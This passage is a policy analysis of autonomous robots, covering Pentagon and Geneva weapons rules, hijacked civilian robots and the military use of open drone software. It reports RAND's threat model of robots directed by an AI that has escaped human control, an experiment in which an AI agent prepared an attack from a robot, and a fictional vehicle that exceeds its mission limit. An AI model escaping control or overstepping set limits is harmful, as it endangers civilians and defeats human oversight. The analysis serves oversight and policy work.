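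CSIS wants the definition to cover both weapons and the software that commands them. This fits the directive's existing test, which is based on what a system can do, not whether it flies. But elsewhere CSIS says the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That could include a program that merges radar tracks or plans a fuel delivery. So many systems would then need senior approval that officials might routinely grant waivers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

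Reviewing every possible mixture would be impractical, because ten types of machine can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before anyone decides how many of each to include. It would be more workable to approve an orchestrator together with a list of machine types, a maximum group size, the decisions the orchestrator may make and what happens when links fail. Adding a new type of attack drone or letting the software choose targets would then require another review, but replacing a scout with an identical one would not.

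Officials would also have to keep track of software updates. A manufacturer might change how its drone identifies vehicles, and a week later the orchestrator's maker might change how it ranks targets. Each company could reasonably call its change minor, but together the changes might send drones after targets the system would not have chosen before. An annual revision of the directive would not catch this. Someone would need the authority to ground the whole group until testers had tried the two updates together.

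## Civilian robots and software turned to hostile use

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons that the US military develops or buys, so its reviewers never see delivery robots or crop-spraying drones. Someone who took control of enough of these machines could still do a great deal of damage. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, warns that an enemy with advanced AI might one day do this on a national scale. Instead of hacking existing machines, hostile users can also build their own with free civilian software, which already flies attack drones and at least one cruise missile.

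### RAND's warning

Vermeer and colleagues write that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. They add that AI may reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI could use it to break into many kinds of robot and then direct them. Those robots would be "one software update or hack away" from acting for an enemy.

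A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or extort someone, and an organised group might carry out a series of assaults. Vermeer and colleagues expect the worst attacks to come from hostile states, or from an AI that has escaped human control. In their main example, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones attack fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. People would also stop trusting robots elsewhere, which would slow the recovery if robots had by then replaced many repair workers.

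Vermeer and colleagues are concerned with legally bought machines that are already inside the country. They worry most about machines from China, where many leading makers of humanoid robots are based, because dependence on those companies could help China spy or commit sabotage. A footnote excludes robots that an enemy state builds and uses in war, so Russia's V2U falls outside the paper.

### What researchers have done to real robots

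The best-documented weaknesses are in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoids and four-legged machines. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of several models. They said an infected robot could infect others nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models, and Makris says the force ignored his attempts to warn it. Unitree had stopped replying to the two researchers in July. Nine days after the disclosure, the company announced it had completed most of the fixes.

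Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed further flaws in a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid on 27 August 2026. Xakep's Russian-language report *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) says he reproduced them on four robots and made an attack spread automatically from one robot to another. He tested this spread with only two robots, in one room. Unitree had closed a related hole in its cloud service in July, but SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed version of the robot's own software by the time Laflamme disclosed the flaws.

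Bluetooth's short range would slow the spread of an infection from two robots in a room to robots across a country. If 20 such robots were scattered at random across a town of 100 square kilometres, and Bluetooth reached 50 metres, an infected robot would have less than one chance in 600 of having another within range at any given moment. Twenty robots in a warehouse would be much easier to infect, as would a swarm of identical robots working within radio range of one another. A nationwide attack would more likely go through a manufacturer's servers, which can reach all of its robots at once.

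Some evidence also supports the part of the warning that involves AI. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran an AI agent on a G1 robot and found that it could move from gathering information to preparing an attack on a target such as the manufacturer's cloud service. The test used 2025 AI, so it is a poor guide to the limits of newer systems. The researchers also found that the robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

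Robots bought from military suppliers can also have security flaws. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found that security varied greatly between manufacturers. It lists significant flaws in a model that allied forces use for reconnaissance and guarding perimeters. INCIBE-CERT, a Spanish cybersecurity response team, disclosed those flaws in October 2025.

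| Part of RAND's scenario | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A stranger takes full control of a commercial robot | Researchers found ways to do this on several Unitree models |
| The takeover spreads between robots | Laflamme demonstrated it with two robots in one room |
| AI helps with the attack | An agent on a G1 got as far as preparing one |
| One attacker controls many makes across a country | None of these cases comes close |
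| AGI directs the robots | An assumption; Vermeer and colleagues found no expert agreement on when AGI might arrive |

### The pyramid of safeguards

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid with safe design at the bottom. Manufacturers would build robots that can work around people and fail without hurting anyone. A robot that could no longer do its job would go and wait somewhere such as a roadside or a landing area. People would monitor the dangerous steps of its work. Physical limits are especially useful because an attacker who rewrites a robot's software still can't make a weak motor grip harder.

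The middle layer is security, which includes protection against physical tampering as well as hacking. Engineers already have methods for protecting these machines, and Vermeer and colleagues think the methods could contain much of the risk if companies applied them properly. Unitree's record suggests that some companies will not apply them properly without pressure.

That pressure would come from the top layer, law and regulation. Governments could make manufacturers liable for harm, set compulsory standards and ban the most dangerous operations. They could also require foreign companies to meet those standards before selling robots in the United States.

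The paper's examples of possible rules partly conflict. One would forbid most wireless reception, so that nobody could hijack a robot while it was working. Others would require an encrypted link to an authorised human controller, a receiver for signals telling the robot to keep away from a site, and a remote command for safe shutdown. Each of these gives an attacker another possible way to interfere with the robot. If any site can broadcast a keep-away signal, a burglar can use one to clear the guard robots from a building. Limiting the signal to trusted sites would require someone to issue and protect the codes for every make of robot. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs in their examples would need careful work before anyone adopted them.

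### Where each robot may work, and what the limits cost

Under the RAND scheme, the rules for a robot would depend partly on where it was used. A machine that only vacuums floors could work in most homes and offices with few rules, but might have to meet extra ones on a military base. The government would ban it from command centres and the Oval Office, where the danger of spying far outweighs the labour saved. Manufacturers would leave out features that a job didn't need and justify any they added. A few combinations would be illegal for civilians everywhere, such as a weapon on a general-purpose robot controlled by AGI.

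Robot vacuums support this emphasis on capability, since a hacker could do more physical damage with one lorry than with a thousand vacuums. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a small British news site, describes a flaw that let strangers control other people's vacuums, but calls the practical risk to most households small.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions that would reduce the risk without some economic loss, because the strength and dexterity that make a robot dangerous are also reasons to buy it. They expect the benefits to outweigh the danger in most settings. Bans would also be difficult to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to check so many machines and companies could obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If restrictions weakened American manufacturers, Chinese ones might benefit, which Vermeer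 and colleagues consider a security risk in itself.

They therefore want dedicated institutions with the authority to weigh security against growth. Their models are financial regulation and American aviation, where separate agencies handle safety rules, accident investigation and security. They admit the comparisons are imperfect, and they do not say which department should be in charge or what role the armed forces should have.

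They also want governments to act soon, while designs are still easy to change. The argument for acting early is most convincing for measures such as secure updates, which would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. Banning AGI from robot controllers is harder to justify on the same grounds, because the ban would sacrifice the most benefit if the technology turned out to be safe and useful.

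### How civilian software reaches armies

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) examines a route to hostile use that involves no hacking. Researchers and hobbyists publish software for others to use and improve, and armies can be among those users.

One example is the Robot Operating System, or ROS, a free set of tools that helps the parts of a robot's software work together. It grew out of a Stanford University project in 2007, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it the closest thing to an industry standard for robot software. The US Army has a version called ROS-Military, or ROS-M. *ROS-Military* (Towler and Bries, 2018) said it was meant to be a central registry of defence robot software that later projects could build on. According to Robotics and Automation News (2021), the Pentagon gets the benefits of open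 development but keeps tight control of its own version.

The Army also built a package called the Robotic Technology Kernel on ROS. MilitarySpot's *Marines Adopt Army Autonomous Software for ROGUE Vehicles* (2021) reports that it supports an unmanned Marine Corps vehicle carrying a launcher for anti-ship missiles. The Army in turn announced in *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) that it was giving the whole ROS community a tool it used in testing combat vehicles.

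Civilian flight software has also been adapted to military use. Betaflight's developers promote it for drone racing and freestyle flying, but Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in attack drones. Ukraine also used ArduPilot, a free autopilot for hobbyists, in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, recalled launching the software from his basement 18 years earlier.

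ArduPilot keeps Ukraine's six-tonne Flamingo cruise missile stable along its pre-programmed route. Dnevnik.hr's *Ukrajinski projektil pogonjen softverom za hobiste*, a Croatian report that draws on New Scientist, says the software can run on hardware costing less than about €90. The missile does not coordinate with other machines, and neither Betaflight nor ArduPilot turns a group of drones into a swarm. But researchers also publish coordination methods, such as the bundle algorithm, which armies can adopt in the same way.

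Armed groups can also use civilian robots and software. Righetti and Boulanin write that the Islamic State has misused commercial drones and open software for almost a decade, partly to get around no-fly zones. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse.

### Openness, and four ways to limit its risks

Righetti and Boulanin think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would do great damage. They propose four changes instead:

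- Universities would teach dual-use risks and cybersecurity within ordinary robotics courses.
- Funders, journals and conferences would ask researchers to assess how others might misuse their work, and reward those who do it well.
- The robotics community would screen high-risk publications and restrict access to some code. People wanting that code would have to identify themselves and state its purpose, as customers of gene-synthesis companies already do.
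- Researchers and companies would agree on unacceptable uses and write them into licences. They could then revoke an offender's access, refuse software updates or sue.

The amount of control would depend on the risk. In one example method, researchers rate the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 3 and multiply the two ratings. A project scoring 1 might need no action, while one scoring 9 would call for drastic measures. An open design for a surgical robot would score lower than finished drone software, which more people could misuse with less effort and on a larger scale.

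Openness has practical benefits for security. Outsiders found the Unitree flaws, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". If the software had been open, outsiders could have inspected the code without breaking in. The chief technology officer of Fire Point, which makes the Flamingo, likewise says that a large community of engineers finds and fixes errors quickly. But people have to do that work, and Righetti and Boulanin cite a survey in which most ROS users admitted investing too little in cybersecurity. They also cite an attempt by unknown people to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program distributed with the Linux operating system.

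Free software also helps groups with little money. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 28,235 contributors to ten open drone projects, including PX4, the leading platform for drone research. A mountain rescue team can use such software without paying for it or writing its own, and would lose far more if public access ended than an army that could afford to hire programmers.

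The argument for limits is that robotics puts weapons within reach of almost anyone. Few groups could make a nuclear weapon even with good instructions, but a motivated individual can assemble a flying weapon from commercial parts and free code. Restricting Betaflight now would achieve little, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. Limits would be more useful for unreleased software, especially a finished package that would let an untrained person send a coordinated group of robots against chosen targets. Withholding the package while publishing the underlying method would hinder science relatively little.

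Deciding whom a licence should exclude is harder. A clause banning all military use would apply to Ukrainian manufacturers, while the Islamic State would presumably ignore it. Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-regulation may lack a firm legal basis, although it can cross national borders. Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and others in calling for rules against arming general-purpose robots, but such rules would not stop an outsider from taking over a robot that Unitree had sold unarmed.

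### A ministry without a list of the robots

When civilian robots are turned to hostile use, the defence ministry may have to respond to an attack by machines that it doesn't own or license and has no records of. An army that loses control of its own drones at least knows how many it has and who made them. A port's robots may belong to a dozen companies, get updates from servers in several countries and be regulated by different agencies, or by none. Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public from them.

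Existing records would help only partly. A civil flight registry does not cover ground robots, and a hijacked drone may still have a valid flight plan. A national AI body might know which companies develop advanced models but not who owns the delivery robots around a port.

Even a complete list would not show which robots an attacker controlled. If 50 of the 1,000 robots in a port district were hijacked, a check that correctly classified 95 per cent of both the hijacked robots and the others would flag about 47 hijacked robots and about 47 uncompromised ones. The planner could stop all 1,000, but some might be carrying medicines or clearing a road for ambulances. The stopped robots would also be obstacles, like the Navy's idle drone boats.

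### Control at sale, by software update and at the place of use

Governments and companies can intervene when someone buys a robot, when its maker changes the software, or when it arrives somewhere sensitive.

| | Who usually has the power | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sale | Trade and safety regulators; exporting countries | Years, as owners replace old machines | Buyers resell robots or build their own |
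| By software update | The manufacturer | Hours or days | Whoever controls the update system can misuse it |
| At the place of use | The site's owner, police or, on its bases, the military | Immediately, if equipment and staff are ready | Protects only the chosen site |

Sales controls keep insecure machines off the market, but they are slow to change the stock of robots already in use. If robots last five years and sales stay steady, a new standard would cover only two-fifths of those in use after two years. The power to restrict sales may also belong to another country. RUSI (2025) found Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout the drone industry and reported that China was restricting Ukraine's access to some materials. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine flight controllers for drones have been developed* describes how Ukrainian companies began making their own flight controllers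 when Chinese manufacturers limited exports of drone parts. Refusing a sale can delay a determined buyer and raise its costs, but it may also create a new supplier outside the seller's control.

Updates reach existing robots much faster, if the maker issues them and owners install them. Laflamme says Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws he found, but Xakep could not establish whether customers had received them. Righetti and Boulanin suggest refusing updates to someone who misuses a robot. On its own, this is a weak sanction because the robot keeps running its old software, and it leaves known flaws that another attacker could use.

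A maker that can stop every robot remotely has a stronger tool, but anyone who breaks into its servers could use it too. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI suppliers addresses a related danger in military purchasing. Vermeer and colleagues would allow updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. If robots charged once a day, a harmful update would take up to a day to reach them all, which would give the maker time to notice, but an urgent repair would take just as long.

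Controlling robots where they are used suits a defence planner best because the ministry can do it at its own gates without first identifying every machine. Guards can exclude all outside robots, and barriers work against ground robots whatever software they run. Electronic boundaries are less dependable because they need the robot to obey a signal, and an attacker may have changed its software. But a busy port cannot turn away every robot, because many have work to do there.

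For sites such as ports that use robot fleets, planners would need agreements with manufacturers before an attack, including a contact who can stop a fleet and a rule on who may give the order. These agreements would be of little use if the manufacturer is in the country behind the attack. In that case, the port would need to be able to cut the robots off from its network and move them out of the way by hand.

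## Proposals for who should be responsible

A port that may have to stop a fleet of hijacked robots and an army whose search drones could drift over a public road both need to decide in advance who can give the order to stop them. A Dutch research centre, an international commission, the British Ministry of Defence and four researchers writing mainly from an Australian military viewpoint have proposed ways to divide this responsibility. Their proposals deal mainly with armed forces and their suppliers, so it is less clear how they would apply to a police officer or a delivery company outside the military chain of command.

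### Dividing the work before a mission

*Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021), written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, divides a military robot's life into development, integration and use. Private companies have a key role in development because armed forces need their help to design the machine and its software. During integration, the armed forces fit the robot into their units, and the soldiers who will use it gain more influence. Once it is in use, it needs continued maintenance, and commanders deal with it at "higher levels of abstraction", which means giving it a task instead of steering it.

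These stages can overlap or repeat. Suppose the maker of the army's search drones issues an update that lets them spread further apart when one fails. The drones are already in use, but the update puts them back into development, because tests of the old spacing no longer show how far the group will spread. Even if everyone cooperated well and the maker told the testers and the commander about the change, they would still need to know which of them could reject it.

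The project drew on six expert sessions, in which more than 200 people worked through scenarios, played games and gave interviews. Its 17-member sounding board included army officers, engineers, the defence company Thales and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. The board held a wide range of opinion for a defence project, but it had nobody from an aviation authority, a police force or a delivery company. Consultation is also better evidence that people recognise a problem than that cooperation has prevented an accident.

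The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, puts more weight on the earliest decisions. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) calls for "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and checking them throughout its life. The commissioners want the same approach in the institutions that use the system.

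For search drones, this would mean deciding, while engineers are still writing the software, what each drone does after losing contact. The US Navy added a comparable safeguard to its drone boats only after one had capsized a towboat.

The commission can only advise, so governments, armed forces and manufacturers would still make the decisions. It offers guidance for each stage of a system's life and separate guidance for states and industry. Its members deliberated for 16 months, met in five regions and received comments from ministries in Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain. This makes the proposal more international than the Hague project, but commenting on a draft does not commit a ministry to following it.

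Some of the same people worked on several of these proposals, so agreement among the proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks. Michel Rademaker led the Hague project and then headed the commission's secretariat. Zena Assaad and Adam Hepworth, who co-wrote the paper on human command, advised the commission, although the commissioners alone are responsible for its conclusions.

Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 2022 said that defence AI had no "single overall owner". The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit handled policy, and the Defence AI Centre handled technical questions. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued directive JSP 936, which told its main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. An outsider with a complaint should therefore be able to find a responsible officer in the Army or the Navy, but the directive did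 not create a single owner for a group that combines drones from both.

An advantage of separating policy from engineering is that the people who write the rules are not under pressure to deliver the software. The Pentagon's reviews under Directive 3000.09 have less of this separation.

The drawback is that a fault can arise for which no single office is clearly responsible. If the eight aircraft in the British trial had drifted out of their area, the cause might have been the company's rule for lost links, a gap in the government laboratory's tests or the area the soldiers chose. A policy office can require the company, the laboratory and the soldiers each to do their part properly, but it would probably learn of a problem caused by the combination only after it had happened.

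### Commanding robots instead of controlling them

Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe what most definitions of this phrase have in common:

- Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions.
- They can intervene, and have time to do so.
- Tests show that the system is predictable and reliable.
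- Someone is accountable for it from design to disposal.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that this standard does not suit machines that have to work through jamming. An operator cannot intervene without a communications link, and waiting for a person to act gives up much of the machine's speed. They propose that officers command robots as they command people, through mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then leaves subordinates to choose the method. Prussian officers developed it about 150 years ago, and NATO now treats it as its main philosophy of command.

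Under this proposal, the commander decides why a mission happens and what it must achieve, and the machine decides how to carry it out. The machine could also split its task and delegate the parts to other machines, so the proposal could apply to a swarm.

Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that a machine can replace a junior officer. They use an earlier assessment that machines can accept risk and show competence, but can only partly understand a commander's intent, follow broad orders or use initiative. Mutual trust does not apply to machines, because a robot cannot return a commander's confidence.

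A fictional mission illustrates the proposal. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot safely reach him, and his commander sends him to hospital on a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one that best balances speed and cover. The vehicle has to report to the commander if it becomes easier to detect than planned. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle has to notify the commander and recommend what to do.

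At first this works well. The track is dusty, which makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports this to the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks its way. The detour would add 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message about this does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

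On a one-hour journey, the vehicle would have exceeded its limit by 72 seconds. Approving that afterwards is reasonable, because the commander set the limit to protect the casualty and the unit, and could judge how far it could be exceeded. However, a boundary beside a civil flight corridor protects people who are not under the commander's authority. If a drone had crossed such a boundary, the commander's approval afterwards would not have made them any safer.

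In the author's judgement, orders to a group of robots should therefore separate the limits that the machines may relax after losing contact from those they may not. Search drones might be allowed to stay out ten minutes longer than planned but never to cross the road. An earlier version of the idea, the "advanced control directives" that a researcher named Devitt proposed in 2023, would suit this well. Officers would set out beforehand what a machine may do in various situations, in directives modelled on the instructions that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

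Hepworth and colleagues also argue that somebody is always responsible for harm, because every deployment results from a chain of human decisions. They would base accountability on the controls and norms of the whole military unit, not only on whether one operator could have intervened. This makes it easier to show that people were responsible than to show which people were. In the opening example, the commander and the programmer were both part of the chain, and each could still blame the other.

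The evidence for human command is thin so far. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle's capabilities are fictional, and its one serious departure from orders turns out well. They cite Lushenko and Sparrow's finding that US military cadets were more willing to serve in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans, which suggests soldiers might accept human command. A trial would have to include missions where the machine misinterprets the commander's purpose, or where staying within a limit means failing the task.

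### What the Geneva group agreed

Governments have been discussing similar questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the member states told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts therefore had to propose what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

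The GGE on LAWS changed its draft several times. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covered weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. It included provisions on human judgement and the chain of command, and limits on how long a weapon could operate, over what area and how many attacks it could make. By the following March, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the draft said that responsibility could not pass to a machine and referred to a "chain of human command and control".

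In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commented on a later draft. According to the ICRC (2026), it would have banned using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It would also have required the weapon's behaviour to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it set out practical measures for human judgement and control.

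The limits on time and area would help a defence planner most, because a weapon with a fixed area and end time is easier to keep away from other people. Civil drone operators file a block of airspace for the same reason. A general duty to use human judgement gives the planner much less information about where the weapon will be.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. All the governments in the group had therefore agreed to the elements, but as a non-binding text, which they asked the Review Conference to "consider and endorse".

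Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, because the talks ran overnight. The difference in dates probably comes from the diplomatic custom of stopping the clock, which lets a meeting run past its deadline and still officially end on the planned day. A United Nations transcript records the chair proposing this before the final session.

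The chair said that the adopted text described the weapons it covered, confirmed that the laws of war applied to them, and required control and human judgement. It also contained measures on responsibility and on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise this judgement and control directly or indirectly. That wording should allow something like human command, where an officer sets limits and a machine works within them.

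The adopted report may not include the December limits on time and area. UNODA lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained afterwards that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement, a category that would include limits on time and area.

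France welcomed the result but listed points that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified weapons, and how accountability would operate in practice. The limits matter for human command because a system could otherwise loosen its own constraints, as the driverless vehicle does in the story by Hepworth and colleagues.

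Before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that the text's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack, that use probably falls outside the description, but the weapon falls inside if they give it a category, such as radar vehicles, and it chooses which ones to attack. The description does not cover unarmed search drones, so the text, like Directive 3000.09, would not apply to the opening example.

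### What the November conference decided

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but ran into the early hours of the 21st. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Neither report mentions whether the conference also endorsed the September elements.

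The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of listing what one might contain. But after two years they could still recommend a voluntary code. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that governments had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

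Most states support a treaty, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) counts more than 100 states in favour of a treaty at the November conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, had counted only 66 of the convention's 128 members as ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. This count may be lower because it is easier to support the idea of a treaty than to accept a particular text.

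None of these majorities could decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed moving towards binding rules. LB.ua reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, even though its army relies heavily on drones.

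### A treaty or the law as it stands

Austria argues for a treaty, saying that governments will otherwise interpret the law in many different ways and weaken it. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but within the convention, because it feared that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and voluntary parts.

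In a companion article to its working paper, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but not a civilian lorry that an army had borrowed.

Russia says that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. The United States delegation praised the September text but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, smaller groups for technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reuters reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

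Other governments stand between these positions. India supported further structured discussion but did not want rules that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology. China and Britain each asked for a mandate that could win broad agreement, and neither called for a treaty in its statement to the preparatory meeting.

Existing law already covers the most obvious worry, since a commander who deliberately sends a group of drones to kill civilians is committing a crime. The case for relying on existing law is weaker where countries have different obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after stating that the word "must" in the text did not bind any country beyond its existing obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires members to review the legality of new weapons. A planner running a coalition exercise could therefore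 receive armed drones from two allies that have different legal duties to review them. A common treaty could remove that difference if both allies joined it.

In the author's judgement, though, the case for a treaty is much stronger for weapons than for sharing space. The Geneva elements concern weapons and the law of armed conflict. Even a strict treaty based on them would not settle which aviation office an army should call when its unarmed drones cross a road in peacetime.

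### A group that drifts towards a flight corridor

One way to compare the possible arrangements is to test each against the same emergency. Suppose an army group of twenty unarmed search drones loses its link to its supervisor. The drones can still communicate with one another, so they keep searching. One fails, and as the others spread out to cover its area, the edge of the group moves towards a delivery-drone corridor three kilometres away. The army has ten minutes before the edge reaches the corridor if it advances at 5 metres per second, or two and a half minutes if it advances at 20.

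The table compares a single owner, a joint coordination cell, a shared registry and common technical standards. The scenario is invented, and the last column gives the author's judgement, not trial results.

| Arrangement | Who decides, and with what power | What happens as the group drifts | Author's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | One defence official approves the system and answers for it | Nothing new, because the owner's decisions came before take-off | Useful for preventing the next incident and settling blame for this one |
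| Joint coordination cell | Military, aviation and police staff can order a recall or clear the corridor | They notice the silence, call the unit and warn the delivery companies | Could succeed in ten minutes but probably not in two and a half |
| Shared registry | Each operator files its own plans, and software compares them | It warns nearby users that the group is silent or outside its block | Good early warning if the army filed a plan, but it cannot turn the drones back |
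| Common technical standards | Regulators, buyers and makers agree on the drones' behaviour in advance | Each drone stops at a fixed boundary, without needing a link | Best chance of keeping the corridor clear, if the boundary is right and the drones know their position |

The cell's chances of success depend on how quickly people pass on messages. If its staff need one minute to notice the silence, two to confirm it with the army unit and two to warn the delivery companies, the whole process takes five minutes. In the slow case, the companies then have five more minutes to move their drones. In the fast case, the army drones enter the corridor while the staff are still on the telephone to the unit. Staff also need the authority to act on what they learn, which the American counter-drone task force probably lacked in the dispute at El Paso.

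A registry is most useful immediately after the link fails, because the area its warning must cover keeps growing. At 20 metres per second, a drone can be 2.4 kilometres away after two minutes, so the warning must cover about 18 square kilometres. After ten minutes it must cover about 450 square kilometres, which would ground most of the drones in a town. A hard boundary in the drones' software would keep the warning area small, so a registry works better when its users also share a technical standard.

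The standard has the great advantage of working when nobody can communicate. RAND's advice on civilian robots also starts with safe design. But the army may resist a rule that makes its drones land whenever they lose contact, because an enemy could then defeat them with a jammer. The army would lose less under a rule that lets the drones keep searching but forbids them to cross the boundary. That rule fails if jamming also stops the drones from working out where they are, so they would need a second instruction, such as to land after a set time without a reliable position.

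A single owner could order the army to buy drones that meet the standard, file its flights in the registry and send staff to the cell. The owner would therefore be more valuable than the short time in the emergency suggests. But a defence official, such as the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems, has no authority over the corridor.

If a ministry could afford only one of these arrangements at first, the author would choose the technical standard. The civil aviation authority should then set the boundary on the side facing the corridor, because people flying there would bear the risk if the army drew it too close.
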